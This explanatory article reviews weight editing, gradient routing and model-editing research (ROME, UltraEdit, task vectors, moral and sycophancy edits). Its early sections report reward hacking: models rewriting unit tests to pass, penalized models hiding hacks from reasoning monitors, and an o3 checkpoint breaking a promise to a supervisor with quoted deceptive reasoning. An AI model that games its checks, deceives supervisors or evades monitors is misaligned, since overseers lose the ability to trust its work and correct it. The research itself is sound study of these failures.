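# Weight editing and gradient routing as ways to shape AI dispositions without grading behavior

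## What does it mean to shape a disposition without grading behavior?

Weight editing and gradient routing control what a neural network learns or retains by acting on chosen parts of it. Developers more commonly shape a model by scoring its outputs and using the scores to adjust the whole network. Related methods build a network from separate modules so that a developer can later remove one. Much of the work on these methods has dealt with facts and skills. It is less settled whether they can also shape a model's dispositions, which are its stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations. Examples include honesty and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

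### How a language model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, each with two main blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so the position of a pronoun can receive information from the name it refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Both blocks read from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position, and add their results back to it. This lets later layers use the results of earlier ones.

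Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For next-token prediction the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A training step moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

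θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by working backward from the loss through the layers. In ordinary training, the step can change any weight that contributed to the output, and nobody chooses where in the network the learning happens.

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same procedure on a smaller set of example responses until the model's responses resemble them. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that this stage is a high-leverage place to influence safety and behavior in Google's Gemini models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more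 likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a person stating a preference, or a second model that predicts such preferences. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both rely on graded behavior, because they update the whole network by comparing its output with a target text or scoring it.

A developer who wants to leave the original weights alone can add an adapter, a small set of new parameters, and train only that. LoRA, the common low-rank kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 LoRA trains about 260,000 numbers instead of about 17 million. An adapter limits which parameters change, but the developer can still train it with a reward, so using one does not by itself remove the grading of behavior.

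### Knowledge, capability and disposition

A model that answers medical questions may have the knowledge that a paracetamol overdose damages the liver, and the capability to work out a safe dose from a child's weight. It may also have the disposition to tell a worried parent that the dose already given was too high, even when the parent plainly hopes to hear otherwise. A model with the knowledge and the capability but not the disposition would reassure the parent anyway.

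The three also differ in how developers test for them. A single question can show whether a model has learned a fact, and a set of problems can show roughly what it is able to do. To identify a disposition, developers have to observe the model in many situations, including ones where acting on the disposition has a drawback, and they can never try them all. Values are even harder to test for, because a value is a disposition that sets what the model aims at, and two models with different aims can act alike for a long time.

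### Two coders with the same score

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train two models to write programs. The grader runs unit tests, which are short checks that the code gives the right answers, and rewards every submission that passes. One model's goal is to write correct programs, and the other's is to pass the tests. A model's "goal" here means whichever of these its choices follow when the two differ. While the test files are locked and the tests are good, a correct program meets both goals, so the two models submit the same code and earn the same reward. Then the developer gives them a problem too hard for either and permission to edit the test files. The first model reports that it failed, while the second rewrites the tests so that its code passes.

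A reward that grades behavior is a function r(x, y) of a task x and an output y. If two models produce the same y for every x in training, their average reward is the same, whatever computation led to it, so the developer cannot tell them apart by their rewards. Which of the two a training run produces then depends on other things, such as what earlier training left in the network and which strategy is easier to learn.

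Real systems have gone wrong in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

An obvious remedy is to let the models edit the tests during training and penalize them when they do. This works to the extent that the developer catches the edits. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentives under an imperfect monitor. Suppose breaking a rule raises the expected task reward by g, and the monitor detects the violation with probability p, which triggers a penalty of c. Breaking the rule then increases expected reward overall whenever g is greater than p × c. In that case, reward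 optimization can favor a model that treats the rule as an obstacle over one that treats it as evidence of what the developer intends. More training can also make the model better at evasion, which lowers p. Baum argues that separate alignment training may not fix this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in only one of them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small case from Google in which a training penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. The shortcuts were reward hacks, or ways of earning a high score that the developer did not intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives fuller figures. Over the run, solution features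 associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and separate from any production model, so the exact sizes deserve little weight, but the direction fits earlier work. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study, OpenAI researchers deliberately included a monitor of written reasoning in the reward. Light optimization produced better-behaved agents, but heavy optimization taught them to hide what they were doing. The accident is also easy to repeat. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that it affected around 8% of training episodes for one model,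 Claude Mythos Preview.

### Telling the coders apart

If behavior under the usual grader cannot separate the two coders, one can try changing what a model believes about the grader. This is what Højmark and colleagues, working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, which described what the grader rewards and what some other party prefers. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which the grader favors one thing and the developer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If G is the grader, D the developer, f a feature of the output and R the rate at which it appears, the measure is the gap

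R(G favors f, D opposes f) − R(G opposes f, D favors f)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties' tastes must conflict for the method to work. In early trials the documents described only one party's taste, and models inferred that the others shared it, so a model that served its users could look just like one that served the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations.

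They then applied it to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive points in training) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The first tests covered harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models favored the grader more as training went on, while the results of conflicts between the other parties changed little.

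In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and 9% of the time when the roles were reversed. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In one hand-picked transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning reads, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement."

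The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader valued completion changed little. The rate fell when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents also had the company's leadership asking for the opposite. Its honesty seems to have depended a good deal on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

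Training a model to cheat strengthened the tendency. On gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after reward-hacking training, but on Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. Growth across the o3 run was also uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not measure the rate in a finished product. They do show that reinforcement learning on outputs can make a model's good conduct depend more on what it believes about the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

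The standard way to keep a model from learning the wrong goal is to add training situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will work on a model that correctly anticipates the grader, because it will score well in the new situations too.

### Supervising the inside of a network

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed using labels to influence a model's internals during training without changing the loss or the reward. They called this mechanistic supervision.

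Suppose a detector flags some of the episodes in which a coding model edits its tests. The developer could lower the reward for each flagged episode, but training would then favor whatever kind of editing escapes the detector. The developer could instead leave the reward alone, use the flag to choose which weights learn from that episode, and delete those weights when training ends. Because a flag doesn't lower the reward, training doesn't directly favor edits that escape the detector. The drawback is that the model does learn to edit tests, at full reward, so the method depends on the habit staying in the weights set aside for it.

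A developer can change the inside of a network during or after training. A weight edit comes after training and changes chosen parameters of the finished model, by a formula or a small optimization. It isn't strictly a form of mechanistic supervision, but it shares the aim of changing one thing in a known place. Gradient routing acts during training. The whole network still produces the output, but in the backward pass each example's label determines which parameters that example may update. Cloud and colleagues prefer to act this early because finding the exact part of a finished network that performs a task has proved very hard. Modular training builds the division into the architecture. Cloud and colleagues cite Gururangan and others (2021), who gave each domain of the training text its own "expert" in every layer. Switching off one expert approximated a model that had never trained on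 that domain.

All of these methods involve some judging of outputs. A weight edit may come from an optimization that makes a particular sentence more probable, which is a small-scale form of grading outputs. The labels that steer gradient routing may come from a classifier that judged the model's answers. A developer may choose where to edit by trying several layers and keeping the one that leads to the best behavior. Developers also usually check how the final model behaves and discard versions that do badly. Whether a method is "non-behavioral" is therefore a matter of degree. Judging a few dozen outputs to pick a layer puts much less pressure on a network than scoring millions of attempts and updating every weight after each batch, even if the same person applies the same standard in both cases.

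## How does a weight edit change a fact, and does the change hold?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the best-known method for editing facts. ROME represents a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in the city of) and an object (Seattle). A good edit makes the model complete the same subject and relation with a new object, such as Paris, however the user words the question, without changing its answers about other buildings.

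ROME is a locate-then-edit method. The researcher first looks for the part of the network that recalls the fact, then computes a change to the weights there.

### Locating a fact

The locating step, causal tracing, runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is an ordinary one. The model predicts "Seattle", and the researcher records its activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each token. In the second run the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's name, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run keeps the noise but restores one recorded activation, at one layer and one token. The amount by which the probability recovers is that activation's indirect effect:

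indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

A large effect suggests that the activation carries information about the fact. Meng and colleagues averaged effects across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLP blocks mattered most at that token, where their effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall a subject's properties as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers then carries those properties to the end of the prompt.

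### Writing a new value

An MLP block contains two weight matrices. The first produces a pattern of neuron activity, which Meng and colleagues treat as a key, k. The second, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. On this view, W works like a lookup table that maps the key for "Space Needle" to a vector carrying the building's properties. Unlike an ordinary table, W stores all its entries in the same numbers instead of in separate cells.

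To get the key, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the neuron activity at the name's last token. To get the new value, it keeps the weights fixed and optimizes a vector v* so that the model answers "Paris" when v* replaces the MLP block's output at that token. The optimization also penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a building.

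The last step is a formula. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys already in use, and V the matching values. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that maps k exactly to v* while keeping ŴK as close as possible to V, in the least-squares sense. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is KKᵀ, a matrix that records how often keys point in each direction and which directions occur together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The term v* − Wk is the output the researcher wants minus the current output, and Λ is that difference after scaling. The edit multiplies a column by a row, which gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

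### A worked edit, and why it leaks

A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Let k = (1, 0) and the new value v* = (0, 1), and let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. Then Wk = (1, 0), the gap is (−1, 1), and the divisor is 1, so the edit adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The new matrix Ŵ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended.

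A second input, x = (0.6, 0.8), stands for some other subject. Its output was (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and is (0, 1.4) afterward, a shift of (−0.6, 0.6). This is 0.6 of the full change because the overlap between the two keys, kᵀx, is 0.6. An input of (0, 1) has no overlap with k, so its output stays the same. Side effects therefore fall mainly on subjects whose keys resemble the edited one.

ROME uses the matrix C to shift an edit's side effects away from inputs that are common in the sample text and onto rare ones. Suppose ordinary text very often produces the key u = (0.6, 0.8), so that C is I + 9uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The same edit then moves the output for u by only about 0.09 of the full change. But it moves the output for the much rarer input (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to u, by 1.18 times the full change, up from 0.8.

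Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so most pairs overlap far less than this. To measure the leakage, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. They count an edit as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on essentially every statement and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For neighboring subjects, which share the old object and should keep it, the old object remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also succeeded on every statement, but the old object remained more probable for only 40.4% of neighbors.

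In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine, while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan did not change. The edited model fills in plausible details that nobody supplied, such as the vaccine, and the scores don't measure this weakness. Edits also work in only one direction, so moving the Space Needle to Paris does not change the answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark. ROME also handles only one fact at a time. Later work has applied the same formula to other targets, such as moral judgments in *CounterMoral* (2026).

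### From one fact to two million

Keeping a model up to date takes thousands of edits. MEMIT, a follow-up by Meng and others, solves for many keys at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, which Fang and others published in 2025, first removes from the update every direction that the keys of preserved facts use. In the worked example, protecting (0.6, 0.8) would leave only the direction (0.8, −0.6) for the edit. The edited key would still reach its new value, and the protected output would not change.

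Both methods can break down when edits arrive in a long series. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, applied 20,000 edits in batches of 100, using ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions. Afterward MEMIT's accuracy on the edited questions was below 0.2% on all three of the main models. AlphaEdit reached 74% on Llama-3-8B and 50% on GPT-J, but 0% on Mistral-7B. (These are open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion parameters.)

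UltraEdit, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, drops both causal tracing and the search for v*. For each edit it runs the model forward once and backward once. The forward pass gives the hidden state h that enters the chosen matrix, and the backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to that matrix's output. UltraEdit rescales both with a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, a step called lifelong normalization. It then computes the change for the whole batch:

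Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV

Each row of H is one edit's hidden state, and the corresponding row of V is the output change indicated by that edit's gradient. The identity matrix I keeps the update small. Average accuracy on the edited questions fell from 84% to 36% without normalization, and to 1% with the running statistics frozen.

With it, Gu and colleagues made two million edits. Llama-3-8B then correctly answered 83% of the questions it had been edited on and 79% of the rephrased versions, only slightly below its scores after 20,000 edits.

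Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *More Edits, More Stable*. They found that a given set of edits succeeds more often when other edits come before it. They theorize that each edit improves the running estimate of what gradients look like, and that well-scaled gradients produce updates that are bounded in size and nearly at right angles to one another. In the terms of the worked example, the overlaps shrink toward zero. The proof assumes that the gradients drift less and less as edits accumulate. Ma and colleagues cannot check this directly, but their running estimates did change less and less. Their editor, StableEdit, adds a warm-up round of edits and corrects for correlations between dimensions.

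### Does the rest of the model survive?

A model can correctly answer questions about two million edited facts and still have lost other abilities. Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit leaves general ability almost untouched. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), who measured different things, report in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that general ability falls sharply once edits pass 20,000.

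| | Gu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Edits at which they tested general ability | Up to 20,000 | 3,000 to 100,000 |
| Models | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B |
| General tests | Sentiment, exam questions, paraphrase detection, logical inference | Sentiment, exam questions, open factual questions, translation, math word problems |
| Finding for UltraEdit | Almost no change | Sharp decline beyond 20,000 edits |

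The results are compatible, because Gu and colleagues stopped testing general ability at about the point where the decline begins. They acknowledge that they did not run these tests after two million edits. Their four benchmarks are also less demanding, since the model only has to choose among a few labels, whereas a translation or a worked math problem requires many correct tokens in a row.

Gu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B scored 78% on unrelated questions after two million edits, but the unedited model scored only 27% on that kind of question. If editing had left unrelated answers alone, the score would have stayed near 27%. The score may have risen because the "unrelated" questions resemble the edited ones, or because the model learned the benchmark's format. In either case, it does not measure whether editing preserved the model's unrelated answers. The claim that UltraEdit can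 handle two million edits is therefore well supported for the edited facts but untested for the rest of the model.

Yang and colleagues propose LocFT-BF, which is ordinary fine-tuning restricted to one place in the network. They argue that fine-tuning had looked weak in earlier comparisons because researchers trained on each fact until the model learned it and never returned to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. With one existing fine-tuning editor on Llama-3-8B, going through all 1,000 facts several times, as is normal in fine-tuning, raised the success rate from 75% to nearly 100%. Yang and colleagues then tried 160 places in that model and chose the second MLP matrix of layer 22.

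After 3,000 ZsRE edits, a model edited with LocFT-BF gave the new answer to 99% of the edited questions, compared with 65% for AlphaEdit, 35% for UltraEdit and 26% for MEMIT. Its general ability score was 57.0, down from 57.3 before editing. In the largest test, Qwen2.5-72B received 100,000 edits and gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions, while its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. It gave the new answer to only 57.6% of the rephrased questions, so many of the new facts depend on the wording used in training.

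The comparison is not quite equal, because LocFT-BF trains on each fact several times and retrains on the accumulated set when a new one arrives, while UltraEdit processes each fact only once. This difference may not matter to a developer who can store all past edits. LocFT-BF also makes editing more similar to grading, since it is supervised fine-tuning toward a target text, with the update confined to one matrix.

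### Does it matter where the fact was?

Locate-then-edit methods assume that a fact is best changed where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They ran causal tracing on each fact, then edited it with ROME at nine different layers, from the first to the last. If the assumption were right, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact.

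Tracing results did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet edits to those facts succeeded.

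Hase and colleagues suspected that replacing a fact might be the wrong task for the comparison, so they also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. The last task copies the setup of causal tracing almost exactly. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

This finding calls for some caution because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. When edits nearly always work, success varies too little for tracing to predict much, and the large share of variation explained by layer choice probably reflects the failures at the last layer. But the finding also held for scores on rephrased prompts and neighboring subjects, for a second dataset and for GPT-2 XL, so a ceiling effect probably doesn't fully explain it.

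The best defense of ROME is that tracing was useful at a coarser level, for choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and edits there do work better than edits at other tokens. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. If so, edits should succeed at many layers. Hase and colleagues reach a similar view: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. In a later search, Yang and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning almost any part of any layer produced near-perfect success on the edited questions.

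If that account is right, an edit may cover up the old fact without removing it. A successful edit would then show that a place in the network can control an answer, but not that the original answer came from there.

### Ordinary questions and free answers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits would fix the errors that real users encounter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets, and edited Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had answered wrongly. Each edit started from the original model. Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, where earlier studies had reported about 96%. Fine-tuning did best at 61%, followed by ROME at 58.5%. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate memory, scored 1.2%.

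Harder questions explain little of the drop, because scores on the older datasets also fell when the researchers changed the scoring. Earlier tests fed the model the correct answer token by token and asked only for the next token, so an early mistake could not affect the later tokens. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. For ROME on Llama-3-8B, a judge model accepted 95% of answers cut to that length but only 48% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. One edited model correctly named the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize but then kept repeating the name. Another gave the right date for April Fools' Day but then added a false statement. When the prompt included instructions, as it would in normal use, acceptance fell less, from 78% to 56%.

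A series of edits lowered success rates much further. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, applied one at a time, the average across methods and models was about 9%. ROME and MEMIT were at 0.2% or lower, and only fine-tuning remained usable, at about 40%.

Defenders of editing can point out that many of these failures come after a correct answer. The edit did store the new fact but damaged the model's ability to stop after answering, which a better editor might preserve. LocFT-BF is the strongest evidence for that reply, since its 99% after 3,000 edits comes from freely generated answers. Wanli Yang led both studies, so the critique and the repair come from largely the same group. The older scores look worse when a judge model grades the answers. In Gu and colleagues' test of this on ZsRE, UltraEdit's accuracy was 53% on Llama-3-8B and 24% on Mistral-7B, compared with 90% and 85% on their main measure.

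### The word "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether an edit encodes the meaning of a new fact or only a link between two names. One edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also tends to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

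The experiments covered nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets, with 2,000 edits each. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B and count only exact matches with the edit's target. Each range runs from the lowest-scoring method to the highest.

| Dataset | Target given to the normal question | Target given to the negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% |
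| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% |

Liu and colleagues describe this as a collapse on all four datasets, but on Wiki-Counterfact the edited models rarely gave the target after "not". The claim holds there only under the looser test, which counts every case where the target is more probable than the old answer. That happened in 76% to 81% of negated prompts. Reversing the experiment gave similar results. On Multi-CounterFact, models edited with the sentence "is *not* English" still answered "English" to the plain question at least three-quarters of the time.

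ROME's formula suggests why. A language model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches the end of the name "Darrieux" it has not processed the word "not". The key at that token is the same in both sentences, and the edited matrix produces the same value. Any effect of "not" has to come from later layers and later tokens, and the search for v* never included a negated sentence. Liu and colleagues compare the result to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. In both cases an optimizer finds the easiest way to produce a particular output, and nothing in its objective requires it to use the meaning of the input.

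The negation test has no baseline, because Liu and colleagues do not report how often unedited models give the true answer after "is not". A model that learned a fact through ordinary training also processes the subject's name before the word "not", and small models often handle negation badly. If the unedited Llama-3-8B regularly completes "Darrieux's native language is not" with "French", the test result reflects a weakness of the model rather than of the edit.

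That objection applies less to their second test, which asked the edited models to judge statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" as true or false. This time the researchers compared the results with the unedited model's, and they excluded statements judged true both before and after the edit. On Multi-CounterFact, Llama-3-8B accepted the new fact in 46% to 77% of cases, depending on the method, and Qwen2.5-7B in 27% to 37%. Many edits changed how the model completes a sentence but not whether it accepts the new statement as true.

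Proponents of weight editing could also reply that the nine methods all belong to one family, which doesn't include UltraEdit or LocFT-BF. They could add that the edit itself could include the missing cases, such as negated or true-or-false versions of each fact. Yang and colleagues improved LocFT-BF's results on CounterFact's reworded prompts by adding varied examples to its training data, and adding these versions might help in the same way. But each added example is another target text for the model to match, so this makes editing more like ordinary fine-tuning.

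## Can a weight edit change a trait or a moral judgment?

A fact has a subject and an object, so a researcher editing a fact knows what should change. A trait such as toxicity or sycophancy has neither, and it appears in answers on thousands of topics. To edit a trait, researchers first have to turn it into something they can compute from weights or activations.

### Subtracting a behavior

The earliest method does not look for the trait's location. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on examples of a behavior and recorded how every weight changed. They called this record a task vector, τ:

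τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

θ_new = θ_pre + λτ

θ_pre stands for the original weights, θ_ft for the fine-tuned weights, and λ for the strength of the edit. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in τ is 0.03. Setting λ to 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and setting it to −1 moves the weight the other way, to 0.47.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with high toxicity scores, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the task vector from the original model instead, the share fell to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. Another baseline, trained to make toxic comments less probable, had the lowest share of toxic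 outputs, at zero, but its perplexity exceeded ten billion, which means it could no longer produce coherent text.

Subtraction works less well on a larger model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that on Llama-2-7B, plain subtraction could not cut toxicity effectively without also harming reasoning and general knowledge. Removing the part that the toxic vector shared with the vectors of seven other models, including models trained on physics books and Roman novels, largely avoided the harm.

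### Editing a moral judgment

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, applied fact-editing methods to moral choices. They kept the format of subject, relation and object, with different contents. In one version, the subject is a situation and the object is what the model would do. For example, a student discussing a group project might credit teammates or exaggerate their own part, and the edit replaces one action with the other. In the second version, the subject is an action and the object is a moral judgment of it.

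Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios in three tiers.

| Tier | What it tests | Source of scenarios | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noticing the moral side of everyday situations | Social Chemistry 101 | 100 |
| 2 | Judging fairly clear cases | ETHICS, Jiminy Cricket, low-ambiguity MoralChoice | 800 |
| 3 | Choosing in hard dilemmas | High-ambiguity MoralChoice | 101 |

Huang and colleagues mainly compared ROME, fine-tuning restricted to certain layers, and in-context editing, which puts the new behavior in the prompt without changing the weights. They also ran MEMIT, LoRA and GRACE on parts of the benchmark. Across nine open-weight models, ROME and restricted fine-tuning most reliably changed behavior in the chosen scenario, whether the new behavior was better or worse than the old one.

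More surprisingly, a single edit also changed moral accuracy, the share of answers that match the benchmark's labels, on scenarios that were not edited. Accuracy moved in the direction of the edit in all three tiers, and it moved more after weight edits than after in-context edits. Whether the edit targeted an action or a verdict made little difference.

Huang and colleagues also compared how easily edits worked in different areas of ethics, using Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Scenarios about justice and virtue were the easiest to edit, followed by commonsense morality and then duties.

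General abilities seemed to survive. On Llama-3-8B, no weight edit moved the average score on any of four ability tests by more than 1.2 percentage points. But one of those tests, a set of school math questions called GSM8K, is hard to trust. The unedited model reportedly solved 99.6% of the problems, while edited versions of the same model solved at most 72% in *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026). A score near 100% from a small model may mean that the answers were graded too generously to detect lost ability.

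### Value, habit or damage?

The edit's effect may have spread from one scenario to many because the edit changed a value. In the group-project example, fairness would now have less influence on the model's decisions, so the model would act differently in any scenario that involves fairness.

It could also mean that the edit changed an answer habit, making a certain verdict or a certain kind of sentence, such as a boast, more probable. Benchmark questions resemble one another, so a habit like this can affect the answers to hundreds of them without any change in the model's goals. Or the edit may, as a side effect, have made the model worse at telling good actions from bad ones.

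The size of the shift helps to separate these explanations. Huang and colleagues balanced the labels, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores about 50%. If a harmful edit lowered accuracy from 90% to 50%, a stuck answer or a loss of judgment would be enough to explain the drop. If accuracy fell to 20%, the model would still have to be telling the options apart, because it would be choosing the worse one far more often than chance. That would rule out simple damage, but not a habit of reversing verdicts.

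Editing in both directions is a useful control, because an edit that only damaged the model should lower accuracy in either direction. The benevolent edits raised accuracy, which suggests that damage isn't the whole explanation. But the study didn't measure how much a sham edit, such as a change of the same size to an unrelated fact, shifts moral answers. It also didn't test reversed questions, such as "Which of these actions should you avoid?" A model whose values had changed should switch its answer when the question is reversed, but a model that had only learned a new habit might not. ROME in particular may create a habit, because edited facts often persist after the word "not".

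Accuracy in the third tier also needs careful interpretation, because some of the benchmark's answers are open to dispute. One scenario asks whether a doctor should end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak if the family requests it. The benchmark counts refusal as the right answer, but thoughtful people disagree about such cases. A change in accuracy there shows that the model agrees with the label more or less often, not that it has become more or less ethical.

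### Sycophancy in one matrix

Sycophancy is a better test of whether an edit can reach a disposition, because researchers can measure it in many situations. Noël (2026), in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, traced it to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The method relies on singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

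W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A weight matrix can be split into parts, each of which responds to one input direction, v, and writes one output direction, u, with strength σ. Noël's edit weakens the strongest part of the chosen matrix. The method chooses the matrix using only the weights, so it needs no examples of sycophantic answers.

A companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports that weakening the direction lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening it raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. The edit failed only on Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the behavior was spread over many directions. Strong edits also impaired other abilities, although on Gemma-4-E2B-it, reasoning improved as sycophancy fell.

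Because the effect runs both ways, the matrix clearly has some control over the behavior, but it may not be the only part of the model involved. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) points to attention instead. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding certain directions to a neutral run reproduced 86% and 98% of the shift for two kinds of sycophancy, but deleting the same directions from sycophantic runs changed behavior by less than 7%. The model apparently carries the same signal in several places. Similarly, successfully editing a fact did not reveal where the model had stored the original.

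A larger problem is that a model could get a perfect sycophancy score by never changing its answers, because the score only penalizes a model for abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Noël's abstracts mention no test of whether the edited models still accept good corrections.

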